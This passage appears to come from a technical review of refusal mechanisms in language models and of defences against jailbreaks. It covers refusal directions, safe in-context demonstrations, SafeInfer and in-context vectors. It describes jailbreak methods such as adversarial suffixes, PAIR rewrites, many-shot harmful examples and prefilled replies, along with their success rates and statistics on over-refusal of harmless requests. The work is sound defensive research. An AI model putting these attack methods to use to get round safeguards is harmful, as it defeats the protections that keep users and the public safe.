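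The refusal and harmfulness signals can also diverge during an answer. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) studied attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. Both signals weakened as this opening grew longer. The refusal signal fell to the level seen with harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal stayed above that level and remained detectable in the text that followed. The researchers' defence restores the refusal signal during the answer. If the refusal signal that safe demonstrations add fades once the reply has begun, a measurement at the end of the prompt could overstate the protection they give. A persistent harmfulness signal doesn't provide protection by itself, because a signal that researchers can detect may have no influence on what the model writes.

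### More than one kind of refusal

Models also decline requests that are too vague, exceed their abilities or assume they have a human body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including several kinds of safety refusal. Most pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions are similar but not the same.

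The 11 directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates when added. Joad and colleagues built a test set on which each unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, adding any of the directions at high strength raised refusals of harmful prompts to 92–100% and refusals of harmless prompts to 93–100%. The resulting refusals differed mainly in wording. One direction led the model to stress that it isn't human, while others produced moral judgements or short expressions of confusion.

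The results for removal were different. On a common pool of prompts, removing any single category's direction undid at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 81.1%. Removing the mixture's direction undid 87.1% of refusals in Qwen-7B and 69.5% in Llama-3-8B. These results may conflict less with those of Arditi and colleagues than they appear to, because Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from three datasets, so their single direction probably already averaged over several kinds of safety refusal.

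A model may refuse in much the same words whether it lacks knowledge or is refusing for safety reasons. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 matched sets of four prompts. For example, a question about finding a phone number could name a fictional person, whose number the model can't have learned, or a real person whose number is private. Each of these prompts had a nearly identical counterpart that the model should answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

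Son and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the hidden states. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to one kind of refusal became pronounced in the last few layers. There, the direction shared by both kinds favoured words such as "sorry", while the direction separating them favoured words about privacy and law at one end and uncertainty at the other. Safe demonstrations may thus strengthen a general tendency to decline, a specific reason for declining, or both. The invented answer "I can't help with that. Her post is private" could strengthen both, because it declines and then gives a reason.

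Part of the shared direction may come from how refusals are phrased in training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studies an OLMo 2 model with about a billion parameters and links the concentration of refusal in one direction to training refusals that repeatedly open with the same words. More varied openings were associated with refusals that were harder to remove. If this holds in larger models, examples that all begin with "I'm sorry" could raise the refusal reading just by making that phrase more likely.

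### Three changes that examples might cause

If safe demonstrations raise the refusal rate on harmful requests, they may have strengthened the refusal signal on harmful requests only, strengthened it on every request, or improved the model's recognition of harm. The table shows what each change would look like on its own. A "disguised" request is a harmful one rewritten to look innocent, such as the question about the flatmate's key put into a short story. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

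| Change caused by the examples | Plain harmful request | Disguised harmful request | Harmless request that sounds dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| More refusal signal on harmful requests only | More refusals, same harmfulness reading | More refusals if the model still registers the harm, otherwise none | No change, unless the model mistakes the request for a harmful one |
| More refusal signal on every request | More refusals, same harmfulness reading | More refusals, even if the model misses the harm | More refusals |
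| Better recognition of harm | Little change if the model already recognized the harm | Higher harmfulness reading, then more refusals | Lower harmfulness reading, then fewer refusals |

Plain harmful requests are the least useful for distinguishing a general push towards refusal from better recognition of harm, although many evaluations consist mostly of them. Disguised requests help only if the experimenter also measures the harmfulness direction, because a disguise that hides the harm from the model needs a different remedy from one that only suppresses refusal. Harmless requests give the clearest contrast, since a general push towards refusal makes the model decline more of them, while better recognition makes it decline fewer.

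In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested whether written safety instructions help models recognise harm or just make them more likely to refuse. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in matched pairs, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They then gave the questions to eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters, with and without three different safety prompts. The models' hidden states already separated the two kinds of question without a safety prompt. Adding one didn't noticeably widen the gap, but it moved the hidden states for both kinds towards refusal. With the official Llama 2 prompt, the share of harmful questions that Orca-2 complied with fell from 54% to 2%, while its refusals of harmless questions rose from 0% to 4%. Llama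 2 complied with no harmful questions even without the prompt, so the prompt only raised its refusals of harmless questions, from 4% to 21%.

This supports a general push towards refusal, but it is weaker evidence against better recognition of harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues measured hidden states at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues later found that the states group by whether the model refuses rather than by whether the request is harmful. Zheng and colleagues also used plain questions, which left the models little room to improve at recognizing the harmful ones. A fairer test would have used disguised requests and measured hidden states at the end of the instruction.

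Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability to notice something from their readiness to report it, offers a way to analyse the refusals themselves. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to language models. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones. Then

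d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into its distance from 50% in standard deviations of a normal distribution. A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 2.3% of safe ones. This gives d′ = 3.0 and c = 0.5. If examples raise the two rates to 93% and 6.7%, d′ stays at 3.0 and c falls to 0, so the model has only become more likely to refuse, not better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. If the rates instead become 93% and 2.3%, d′ rises to about 3.5.

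Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly changed c. In all 13 models they tested, c was lower with instructions that emphasized refusing than with instructions that emphasized answering (0.30 against 0.55 on average). The effects on d′ were smaller, and their direction varied between models. Examples may have a different effect from instructions because they can show which requests to refuse. If they raised d′, they could have improved the model's recognition of harm or strengthened refusal only where the model already recognized harm, and only the harmfulness reading can distinguish these cases.

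### Testing for cause

Activation patching can test whether the shift along the refusal direction causes the extra refusals. The steps below compare runs on the same request.

1. **Measure.** Record the hidden state without examples, h₀, and with examples, h₁, at the same layer and the same token of the request. The shift that the examples cause along the refusal direction is Δ = (h₁ − h₀) · r̂.
2. **Remove.** Keep the examples in the prompt and replace h₁ with h₁ − Δr̂. This resets the refusal reading to its value without the examples and leaves everything else as it was. Check whether refusals fall.
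3. **Insert.** Take the examples out and replace h₀ with h₀ + Δr̂. Check whether refusals rise.
4. **Control.** Repeat all of this with benign demonstrations of equal length, in which the assistant helps with harmless requests.

Suppose the refusal reading is 2.0 without examples and 3.5 with them, so Δ is 1.5. Removing Δ brings the reading back to 2.0. Projecting out the whole direction, as Arditi and colleagues do, would bring it to 0 and also remove the refusal signal that the request produces by itself. Refusals would then probably fall even if the examples had never acted through this direction, so full removal can't show whether they did.

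Suppose also that the model refuses 40% of a set of disguised requests without examples and 70% with them. If removing the shift while the examples are present lowers the rate to 45%, then 25 of the 30 extra percentage points depend on the shift. If adding the shift without the examples raises the rate from 40% to 60%, the shift alone can produce 20 of those points. If adding the shift increases refusals but removing it has no effect, then the refusal direction can cause refusals, but the examples can also cause them another way, as the safety guidelines in Llama 2's system prompt appear to. If removing the shift reduces refusals but adding it has no effect, the shift's effect probably depends on something else that the examples supply.

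Attention heads in later layers can draw on the examples again and rebuild the removed refusal signal, so the experimenter should reset the reading at every later layer as well. The two runs may also produce different words in their replies, which leaves no matching token to compare. One solution is to feed the same reply through both runs, as in the flattery experiment by Heyman and Vandeputte.

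The refusal direction may change when the prompt contains more text. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) checked for such a change between prompts that only made a tool available and prompts that asked the model to use it. The researchers estimated a separate refusal direction for each condition and tested how well it distinguished refusals from compliance in the other. The scores ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so using a shared direction was reasonable for most models. Researchers should run the same check on prompts with and without safe demonstrations before comparing readings between them.

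Controls of equal length matter because extra text takes attention away from the request. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended either an adversarial string (text optimized to prevent refusal) or a random string of the same length. The refusal reading stayed high with the random string but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one. The attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the adversarial string. Safe demonstrations also draw attention away from the request, so to increase refusal they have to add more refusal signal than they displace.

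Benign demonstrations aren't a neutral control because they show the assistant helping, which may lower the refusal reading and make the effect of the safe demonstrations look larger. Comparing both with a gardening passage of the same length would show how much of the difference comes from this. For the insertion step, adding a random vector of the same size would also be a useful control, since a large enough disturbance might change the model's answers whatever its direction.

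The same procedure works for the harmfulness direction, using hidden states from the end of the instruction. If safe demonstrations help the model recognize harm, resetting the harmfulness reading there should also reduce the later rise in the refusal reading. If the refusal reading rises as much after the reset, the examples are strengthening refusal without relying on the harmfulness direction.

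## Refusal examples placed in the prompt

In-context defence places one or two safe demonstrations before the user's question and changes nothing else. Wei and colleagues first posted the method in 2023, with a theory of why so few examples might be enough and tests on Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen-7B and GPT-4. The examples stopped some jailbreaks almost completely and barely affected others. Tests on newer models have mostly found smaller gains.

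### Making and placing the examples

To create refusal examples, a developer needs a few harmful requests and a model that refuses them. Wei and colleagues drew requests at random from AdvBench, a standard set of about 500, sent them to Vicuna without any jailbreak, and used its refusals as the example answers. In one example, the user asks for a tutorial on making a bomb, and the assistant apologizes, declines, and adds that making one is illegal and could seriously hurt people. All four models received Vicuna's refusals.

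The examples go at the start of the conversation, formatted as earlier turns, so the refusals look like the model's own previous replies. The real question follows. The same examples precede every question, including harmless ones, because the developer doesn't know in advance which users mean harm. Wei and colleagues repeated the selection three times and averaged the results.

The test requests also came from AdvBench, so some may closely resemble the examples. The results are therefore weaker evidence about kinds of harmful request that AdvBench doesn't contain.

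### A model with two ways of answering

The theory treats a chat model as a mixture of two probability distributions over text, one harmful and one safe:

P = λPₕ + (1 − λ)Pₛ

Here Pₕ produces harmful answers, Pₛ produces safe ones, and λ is the weight of Pₕ. Safety training makes λ small, though probably never zero. Every answer has a harmfulness between 0 and 1, and a prompt's risk is the average harmfulness of its answers. Wei and colleagues then make three assumptions.

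1. Both distributions give any request the same probability, so only the answers distinguish them.
2. Within either distribution, the answer to a request doesn't depend on the earlier conversation.
3. The most probable safe answer to a harmful request is more than e^Δ times as probable under Pₛ as under Pₕ, for some Δ above zero. The most probable harmful answer favours Pₕ by at least the same factor.

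Under these assumptions, the examples act as evidence about which distribution the conversation comes from, so this is a Bayesian account of in-context learning. The requests cancel out because both distributions give them equal probability. Each refusal favours Pₛ by a factor of more than e^Δ, and the factors multiply. After k safe examples, the whole prompt is at most e^(−kΔ) times as probable under Pₕ as under Pₛ. Wei and colleagues use this to show that the model's risk differs from the risk under Pₛ by at most

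2/(1 − λ) × e^(−kΔ)

Requiring this to be no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, and solving for k, gives the theorem for safe examples:

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/(1−λ) + ln 1/ε)

For harmful examples, the goal is to bring the risk within ε of the risk under Pₕ. The bound is the same except that ln 1/λ replaces ln 1/(1−λ).

Suppose λ and ε are both 0.01 and Δ is 2, so each answer favours its own distribution by a factor of about 7.4. For safe examples, the bound is (0.69 + 0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.65, which rounds up to 3. For harmful examples, it is (0.69 + 4.61 + 4.61)/2 = 4.95, which rounds up to 5.

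Wei and colleagues point out that this asymmetry fits their experiments, where one or two safe examples were enough for a defence but attacks used up to 20 harmful ones. However, the asymmetry comes from the model's starting point. With λ = 0.01, the risk of a plain harmful request is already within 0.01 of the risk under Pₛ, so no safe examples are needed to meet the tolerance, although three would also meet it. Harmful examples have to overturn a strong tendency to answer safely. If each one favours Pₕ by a factor of exactly e², Bayes' rule gives the harmful distribution a weight of 97% after four examples and 99.6% after five, so all five are needed to guarantee a risk within 0.01 of the risk under Pₕ.

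The theorem is therefore of little use for plain requests, and jailbreaks can fall outside its assumptions. A jailbreak surrounds the request with text that may be much more common in conversations where the assistant complies, which would violate the first assumption. The surrounding text then counts as evidence for Pₕ, and the theorem doesn't limit how strong this evidence can be.

The second assumption is also restrictive, because it means that examples can only shift the weight between two fixed ways of answering. If a disguised request would get a harmful answer even under the safe distribution, adding examples can't fix that. The theorem also covers only the probabilities of texts, not hidden states, so a shift towards Pₛ could involve a stronger refusal signal, a stronger harmfulness signal or something else.

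### Results on the original models

The table gives attack success rates with zero, one and two safe examples, in that order. A transferred suffix is text an attacker has optimized on other models and added to the request. In PAIR, a second model rewrites the request. For GCG and AutoDAN, the attacker optimized the added text against the target model with the safe examples already in its prompt. These two attacks require access to the model's internals or token probabilities, and Wei and colleagues ran them only on the three open models.

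| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffix | 60%, 12%, 4% | 21%, 0%, 0% | 35%, 22%, 21% | 1%, 0%, 0% |
| PAIR | 59%, 51%, 48% | 26%, 16%, 2% | 43%, 14%, 12% | 20%, 8%, 2% |
| GCG, against the defence | 95%, 81%, 75% | 38%, 26%, 20% | 63%, 38%, 24% | – |
| AutoDAN, against the defence | 91%, 86%, 81% | 54%, 36%, 27% | 55%, 47%, 23% | – |

On Vicuna, two examples almost eliminated successful attacks using the transferred suffix, a strange string of text, but prevented only about a fifth of the successes of PAIR, which rewrites requests fluently. Qwen showed the opposite pattern: PAIR's success rate fell from 43% to 12%, while the suffix still worked 21% of the time. The benefit depends on the combination of model and attack, so a result for one combination is a poor guide to another.

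An attacker who can optimize against the examples still often succeeds. Vicuna still gave unsafe answers to 75% of requests under GCG and 81% under AutoDAN. Across the three open models, two examples lowered GCG's average success rate from 65% to 40%. Both attacks ran for only 100 steps, so a longer attack might succeed more often.

These figures are also a rough test of the theory. If Δ depends only on the examples, two safe examples should reduce the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor for any request. On Vicuna, the odds fell by a factor of 36 for the transferred suffix (from 60:40 to 4:96) but only 1.6 for PAIR (from 59:41 to 48:52). This doesn't disprove the theory, because an average can hide large differences between requests. If PAIR succeeded almost every time on half of the requests and almost never on the rest, even a large drop in the odds for each request could leave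 the average nearly unchanged. PAIR can also keep rewriting a request that fails. Still, a single value of Δ would have predicted these results poorly.

Wei and colleagues compared the method with a written safety reminder in the system message. Two examples did better than the reminder in every test except one, where both reduced the attack success rate to 0%. On Vicuna, for instance, the transferred suffix still succeeded 39% of the time with the reminder. Developers can also combine examples with written instructions. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests this combination with three refusals.

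### Safe examples against harmful ones

An attacker can use the same technique by filling the user's message with examples in which the assistant complies. Wei and colleagues tested this on Vicuna, placing the developer's refusals first, then the attacker's examples, then the harmful question. The table shows attack success rates.

| Safe examples | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
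|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

One refusal example offsets one harmful example, but it lowers the attack's success rate much less when there are five. When the prompt has ten harmful examples and two refusals, the attack still succeeds 56% of the time, down from 87% without the refusals.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first refusal. When the prompt contains ten harmful examples, the first refusal reduces the odds of an unsafe answer by a factor of 4.7, and the second reduces them by a further factor of 1.1. In the theory, each refusal is separate evidence, so the second should have about as much effect as the first. Perhaps the first refusal already gives the model most of the information that two would.

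A later experiment also suggests that additional refusals have little effect. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 32 harmful examples, and 63.5% of attacks succeeded. Ten safe examples lowered this rate only to 55.0%. A single safe example lowered it to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt, but to 4.2% when placed after the question. Ten safe examples had even less effect on GPT-4o (from 10.2% to 9.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 10.5% to 9.8%). The researchers were proposing placement after the question, so they had less reason to look for the best version of the older method.

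Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, obtained a better result on the same Llama model. Against 50 harmful examples, in-context defence lowered the attack success rate from 34.5% to 14.5%. Three of the researchers had also worked on the original method, so this isn't an independent test. The two studies used different judge models and probably different examples, and either could explain some of the gap. When an attacker supplies hundreds of harmful examples, refusals at the start of the prompt help only slightly.

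Chen, Zhang and colleagues also looked at hidden states, which the theorem doesn't cover. They placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful question and recorded the hidden state at the last token. With one example, the states lay among those of ordinary harmful requests. As examples were added, the states moved steadily towards those of harmless requests, and with 16 they had crossed to the harmless side. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the end of a prompt are grouped by whether the model is about to refuse, so the movement may show only that the model was becoming less likely to refuse. It doesn't show that the model stopped recognizing the harm, or that safe examples move the states back along the same path.

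### Tests on newer models

In the retest by Chen, Wei and colleagues, average results across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B followed the pattern that the original paper found on Vicuna. The defence lowered the success rate of transferred suffixes from 34.9% to 9.9% and of PAIR from 33.3% to 21.5%. It reduced the success of the ReNeLLM jailbreak (58.3% to 20.3%) much more than that of the Skeleton Key jailbreak (53.4% to 40.8%). On Qwen, Skeleton Key worked slightly better with the safe examples in place (48.0%) than without them (42.9%).

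Chen, Wei and colleagues also tried to defend against Skeleton Key with examples that refused ReNeLLM prompts. The attack's average success rate was 42.5%, no better than with ordinary refusals. It fell to 20.4% when they added 100 refusals of Skeleton Key prompts to a large collection of refusals and used the ones most similar to each question as examples. Examples that resemble the attack seem to help more, but someone has to notice a new attack before adding refusals of it. The prompt containing these examples also included an instruction to answer safely, which may account for some of the improvement.

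*Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) found almost no benefit from safe examples. It reports the share of harmful prompts that each of nine models blocked, averaged over a range of jailbreaks. The rows for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B in the results table are nearly identical in every column, which suggests a copying error, so the other seven models are a safer guide. Among those seven, Llama-3-8B gained the most, blocking 71.7% of prompts with the examples and 68.9% without them. Llama-3.1-8B blocked fewer with the examples, 56.2% compared with 63.1%. The two largest models, Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2-72B, changed by +0.4 and −1.2 percentage points. The researchers were comparing in-context defence with their own method, which adjusts hidden states directly.

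Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared 16 defences on Llama-3.1-8B and found that safe examples in the prompt gave a moderate benefit. They lowered the average success rate of nine attacks from 34.0% to 20.2%, though only one of the other 15 defences left a higher average. The success rate fell from 40% to 0% for an attack based on ciphers and from 42% to 16% for one based on nested fiction. The examples had much less effect on AutoDAN, which fell from 76% to 66%, and on PAIR, which fell from 22% to 20%.

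The written safety reminder did much better than the examples in this comparison, averaging 6.4%, the opposite of the order Wei and colleagues found. In *Jailbreak Antidote*, the reminder also matched or beat the examples in all seven models with usable figures. Newer models may follow written instructions more reliably than 2023 models did, although the studies also used different attacks and examples.

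Mia and colleagues also tested safe examples on agents, which plan and use tools before giving a final answer. The examples lowered the success rate of one attack from 25.0% to 19.2% and of another from 17.3% to 13.5%, but raised that of a third from 11.5% to 15.4%. Judging by the percentages, each change amounts to only two or three tasks. Under the third attack, 93% of the agent's plans were unsafe with the examples and 91% without them. Most of the final answers were safe either way, so testing only the final answers would have missed the unsafe planning.

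### Helpfulness and over-refusal

Wei and colleagues measured helpfulness with GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and MT-Bench, which scores answers to open-ended questions out of 10. With two safe examples, Vicuna's score fell from 70.3 to 69.8 on GLUE and from 6.68 to 6.59 on MT-Bench. GPT-4's score rose from 88.1 to 89.4 on GLUE and from 8.89 to 9.24 on MT-Bench. These results don't suggest a serious loss of helpfulness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found similarly small losses with ten examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 78.1% to 77.2%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 63.5% to 62.0%.

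A direct comparison of answers was less favourable. *Jailbreak Antidote* compared each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of the same model without a defence, so 50% would mean no difference. With safe examples, the seven models scored between 35.2% and 42.7%. Comparing two replies can reveal that one is curt or less thorough, which questions with one correct answer don't show. A model that has just seen two short refusals might well write shorter answers, but the comparison doesn't identify why the scores were lower.

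The original paper didn't test for over-refusal. Wei and colleagues wrote that wrongly rejecting harmless prompts is not a concern with their method, citing GLUE and MT-Bench. But neither benchmark tests harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the ones most likely to be wrongly refused. A model could keep its scores on both and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

Mia and colleagues measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, on the 250 harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.0% of them without the examples and 7.2% with them, a drop of two prompts. Qwen3.5-4B went from 2.4% to 7.6%, or 13 more refusals. Other defences often raised over-refusal far more. The written reminder that worked so well on Llama-3.1-8B raised its over-refusal to 22.0%, and a defence that paraphrases each request cut the average attack success rate to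 0.7% but raised over-refusal to 33.2%. In-context defence therefore gave Llama-3.1-8B weak protection and barely changed its over-refusal, although three other defences did better on both measures.

XSTest also contains plainly harmful prompts, so the signal detection measures that Gupta and Tanwisuth used can show whether the examples made the models better at separating harmful from harmless requests. On Qwen3.5-4B, unsafe answers to the harmful prompts fell from 3.7% to 0.5%. If every other answer to those prompts counts as a refusal, d′, which measures separation, rises only from about 3.8 to 4.0, while c, which measures bias toward answering or refusing, falls from 0.1 to −0.6. Most of the change is therefore a greater tendency to refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, neither measure changes much. The Qwen estimate is based on only a few unsafe answers, and because the harmful prompts are undisguised,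 it can't show whether the examples would help the model recognize a harmful request inside a jailbreak.

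## Turning safe examples into a vector

SafeInfer, a method by Banerjee and colleagues, condenses about 100 prompts full of refusals into one vector and adds it to the model's hidden states on every request. A separate decoding step then changes how the model picks each token. The two steps together cut attack success sharply, mostly because of the decoding step. The vector alone gives moderate protection on some sets of harmful questions and makes the model less safe on others.

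### How SafeInfer builds its vector

Each of the 100 prompts contains ten harmful questions with safe answers, and then one more question without an answer:

p = (q₁, a₁), (q₂, a₂), …, (q₁₀, a₁₀), q₁₁

The two sample answers in Banerjee and colleagues' appendix differ in style. One is "I do not answer this because it is harmful." The other has no stock refusal phrase and says it is unethical to stop women, or any other group, from exercising their rights.

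The remaining steps follow the function-vector method of Todd and colleagues. If attnₗⱼ(p) is the output of head j in layer l on prompt p, and |P| is the number of prompts, the head's average output is

āₗⱼ = (1/|P|) Σ attnₗⱼ(p), summed over all the prompts

Adding up these averages gives the safety amplification vector:

SV = Σ āₗⱼ, summed over the selected heads

At run time, the software adds the vector to the hidden state h at one layer:

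h′ = h + γ · SV

In both Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, that layer is the ninth, a little under a third of the way up, and γ is 0.5. If only two heads were selected, with average outputs (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.6), SV would be (0.6, −0.4), and a hidden state of (1.0, 1.0) would become (1.3, 0.8). The method makes the same addition for every request, harmful or harmless.

### Decoding against a harmful model

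For the decoding step, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Where the original might start with "Sorry", this copy tends to start with "Sure". At every token, the software runs both models and penalizes tokens that the harmful copy favours. Let M′(x) be the probability of token x in the model with the vector, and H(x) its probability in the harmful copy. The score of each token is

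score(x) = M′(x) − λ · C(x)

where λ is 0.99 and C(x) is the larger of M′(x) and H(x), rescaled so that C sums to 1 over all tokens.

Suppose M′ gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and everything else 0.1, while the harmful copy gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The larger values are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.33, 0.6 and 0.07. "Sorry" then scores about 0.17 and "Sure" about −0.19. If the two models agreed on every token, C would equal M′ and the ranking of tokens wouldn't change, so in principle the step shouldn't change harmless answers. But it takes far more computation than adding a vector, because it runs a second model of the same size at every token.

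### The vector on its own

Banerjee and colleagues also tested each part separately. The table gives attack success rates on six sets of plain harmful questions, without any jailbreak.

| Test set | Llama 2, no defence | Vector only | Decoding only | Mistral, no defence | Vector only | Decoding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.50% | 4.00% | 5.50% | 69.50% | 66.50% | 30.50% |
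| AdvBench | 20.00% | 14.62% | 1.92% | 65.00% | 54.23% | 22.31% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.09% | 23.64% | 5.45% | 59.09% | 49.09% | 36.36% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.55% | 19.92% | 2.34% | 52.12% | 46.60% | 35.03% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.00% | 45.57% | 8.85% | 72.42% | 70.42% | 50.57% |
| HarmEval | 21.63% | 14.55% | 1.82% | 35.09% | 46.35% | 34.55% |

On average across the six sets, the vector alone lowers Llama 2's rate from 29.6% to 20.4%, decoding alone lowers it to 4.3%, and the two together lower it to 3.1%. Mistral's average rate falls from 58.9% to 55.5% with the vector, 34.9% with decoding and 31.7% with both. Adding the vector to decoding therefore lowers the average rate by only one to three more percentage points. On AdvBench, Llama 2 did slightly worse with both (2.69%) than with decoding alone (1.92%), a difference of about two answers.

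Some of the vector's effects are too large to be chance, including the fall in unsafe answers on HEx-PHI and the rise on HarmEval in Mistral, which amounts to roughly 60 more unsafe answers to about 550 questions. Smaller changes could be noise, such as the 18 more unsafe answers Llama 2 gave to 700 questions on TechHazardQA, or its improvement of about 11 answers in 200 on AdvBench. Llama 2's undefended rate of unsafe answers on HarmEval is 21.63% in one table and 12.73% in another, a gap larger than the vector's apparent benefit on that test set.

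The topic of the questions doesn't explain where the vector fails. With the vector, Llama 2's rate on biotechnology questions in TechHazardQA rose from 52% to 61%, but its rate on NicheHazardQA questions about using advanced technology to create weapons fell from 37% to 20%.

Banerjee and colleagues also asked for harmful content as computer code, with prompts that begin "Write a function that performs". The vector had almost no effect on Llama 2, which went from 86.85% to 87.71%. When the prompts also asked for step-by-step code, Mistral went from 41.42% to 49.28%. Both sample questions in the appendix use the "Write a function" wording, so at least some of the examples behind the vector were refusals of this kind of prompt.

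These code prompts also provide the best evidence for the vector. On Llama 2, decoding alone lowered the rate to 28.28%, and adding the vector lowered it to 16.57%. A small push towards refusal might not change the model's most likely token alone, but could do so once decoding has penalized compliant tokens. In that case, the vector-only figures would understate the vector's value as part of the full method.

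The vector mostly failed on a Llama 2 model that Banerjee and colleagues had edited with ROME, an algorithm that rewrites individual facts stored in a model. They edited it because earlier work had found that such edits can weaken safety. With the vector, the attack success rate rose on four of the six test sets, including from 24.45% to 35.45% on HEx-PHI, and fell by one percentage point on the other two. The decoding step alone brought the rate below 8% on all six.

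Banerjee and colleagues report jailbreak results only for the full method. On AdvBench requests, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 52% to 2% and AutoDAN's from 44% to 4%. These results aren't evidence for the vector, because decoding accounts for much of the improvement on plain questions. The over-refusal figures also cover only the full method. On XSTest, Llama 2's rate rose from 17.83% to 20.09%, and Mistral's stayed at 5.22%.

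Banerjee and colleagues varied the vector's strength, γ, between 0 and 1.2 with decoding switched on. Below 0.5, attack success stayed the same but over-refusal was higher. Above 0.5, both rose, though attack success rose only slightly. If the vector only pushed the model towards refusal, attacks should succeed less often as it gets stronger. The rise in both suggests that the vector also contains something unhelpful, or that adding too much of it disrupts the model. When Brumley and colleagues tried to change the strength of function vectors, the model produced incoherent text.

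### Weak points in the design

The choice of attention heads is a likely reason for the vector's weak effect. Banerjee and colleagues followed Todd and colleagues in ranking heads by their average causal effect across several general tasks, not by their effect on refusal. Heads that help a model produce antonyms may contribute little to refusal.

Other researchers have looked for safety heads directly. *How to Make LLMs Safer?* identifies heads that respond strongly to harmful prompts and heads that contribute to refusal, then scales up their outputs. Under GCG attacks, this raised the share of LLaMA3's answers that a judge model rated safe from 77% to 99%. *AISA* (2026) finds that the outputs of certain heads near the last tokens before the reply separate harmful from harmless intent especially well. Neither result shows that SafeInfer uses the wrong heads, but comparing its heads with those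 found in these papers would be an easy check.

A second weakness is that the vector is a plain average, so it keeps everything the 100 prompts have in common, not only the refusals. The prompts have the same question-and-answer layout, and their final questions presumably ask for something harmful too, since they come from the same collection. Subtracting the average over a second set of prompts, with the same final questions but benign demonstrations, would remove most of what the two sets share and leave more of what the refusals contribute.

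Banerjee and colleagues also drew the examples from a test set, HarmEval, their own collection of about 550 questions in 11 categories. They used the same collection to train the harmful copy. They then tested on 100 questions per category, or all of them if there were fewer. HarmEval has about 50 per category, so the test would have included the questions that supplied the examples. This overlap should have favoured the vector, but in Mistral the vector did the most damage on HarmEval.

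Banerjee and colleagues didn't test leaving the ten examples in the prompt, so we can't tell whether condensing them into a vector increased or reduced protection. They also didn't compare the vector with a control, such as a vector made from benign demonstrations or a random one of the same size, or measure whether it moved hidden states along the refusal or harmfulness direction. SafeInfer's results show that adding the vector changes the outputs, but not that this happens because its examples were safe.

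### In-context vectors

Liu and colleagues did compare a vector with the same examples left in the prompt, although their main task was rewriting offensive comments. Each example pairs an offensive sentence x with an inoffensive version y. The model processes x and y separately, and the software records the last token's hidden state at every layer. Joining these end to end gives one long list per sentence, h(x) or h(y). The in-context vector v is the list of length 1 that maximizes

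(1/k) Σ [v · (h(yᵢ) − h(xᵢ))]²

over the k pairs. In other words, it is the direction along which the polite and offensive versions differ most. Unlike SafeInfer's average, this recipe starts from differences, so it removes much of what x and y have in common.

The software then splits v back into one piece per layer. At every layer and every token, it adds λ times that layer's piece to the hidden state and rescales the result to the hidden state's original length. For example, a hidden state of (3, 4) has length 5. Adding (1, 0) gives (4, 4), with a length of about 5.66, and rescaling to length 5 gives roughly (3.54, 3.54). Rescaling keeps hidden states at a size that later layers normally receive.

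The test used five example pairs and 670 other comments, and a classifier labelled the rewrites that were still toxic. Word overlap (ROUGE-1) measures how closely the wording of each rewrite matches a human rewrite.

| Method | Falcon-7B, toxic | Word overlap | Llama-7B, toxic | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 79.84% | 72.60 | 71.60% | 73.15 |
| Examples in the prompt | 73.09% | 73.58 | 66.81% | 74.19 |
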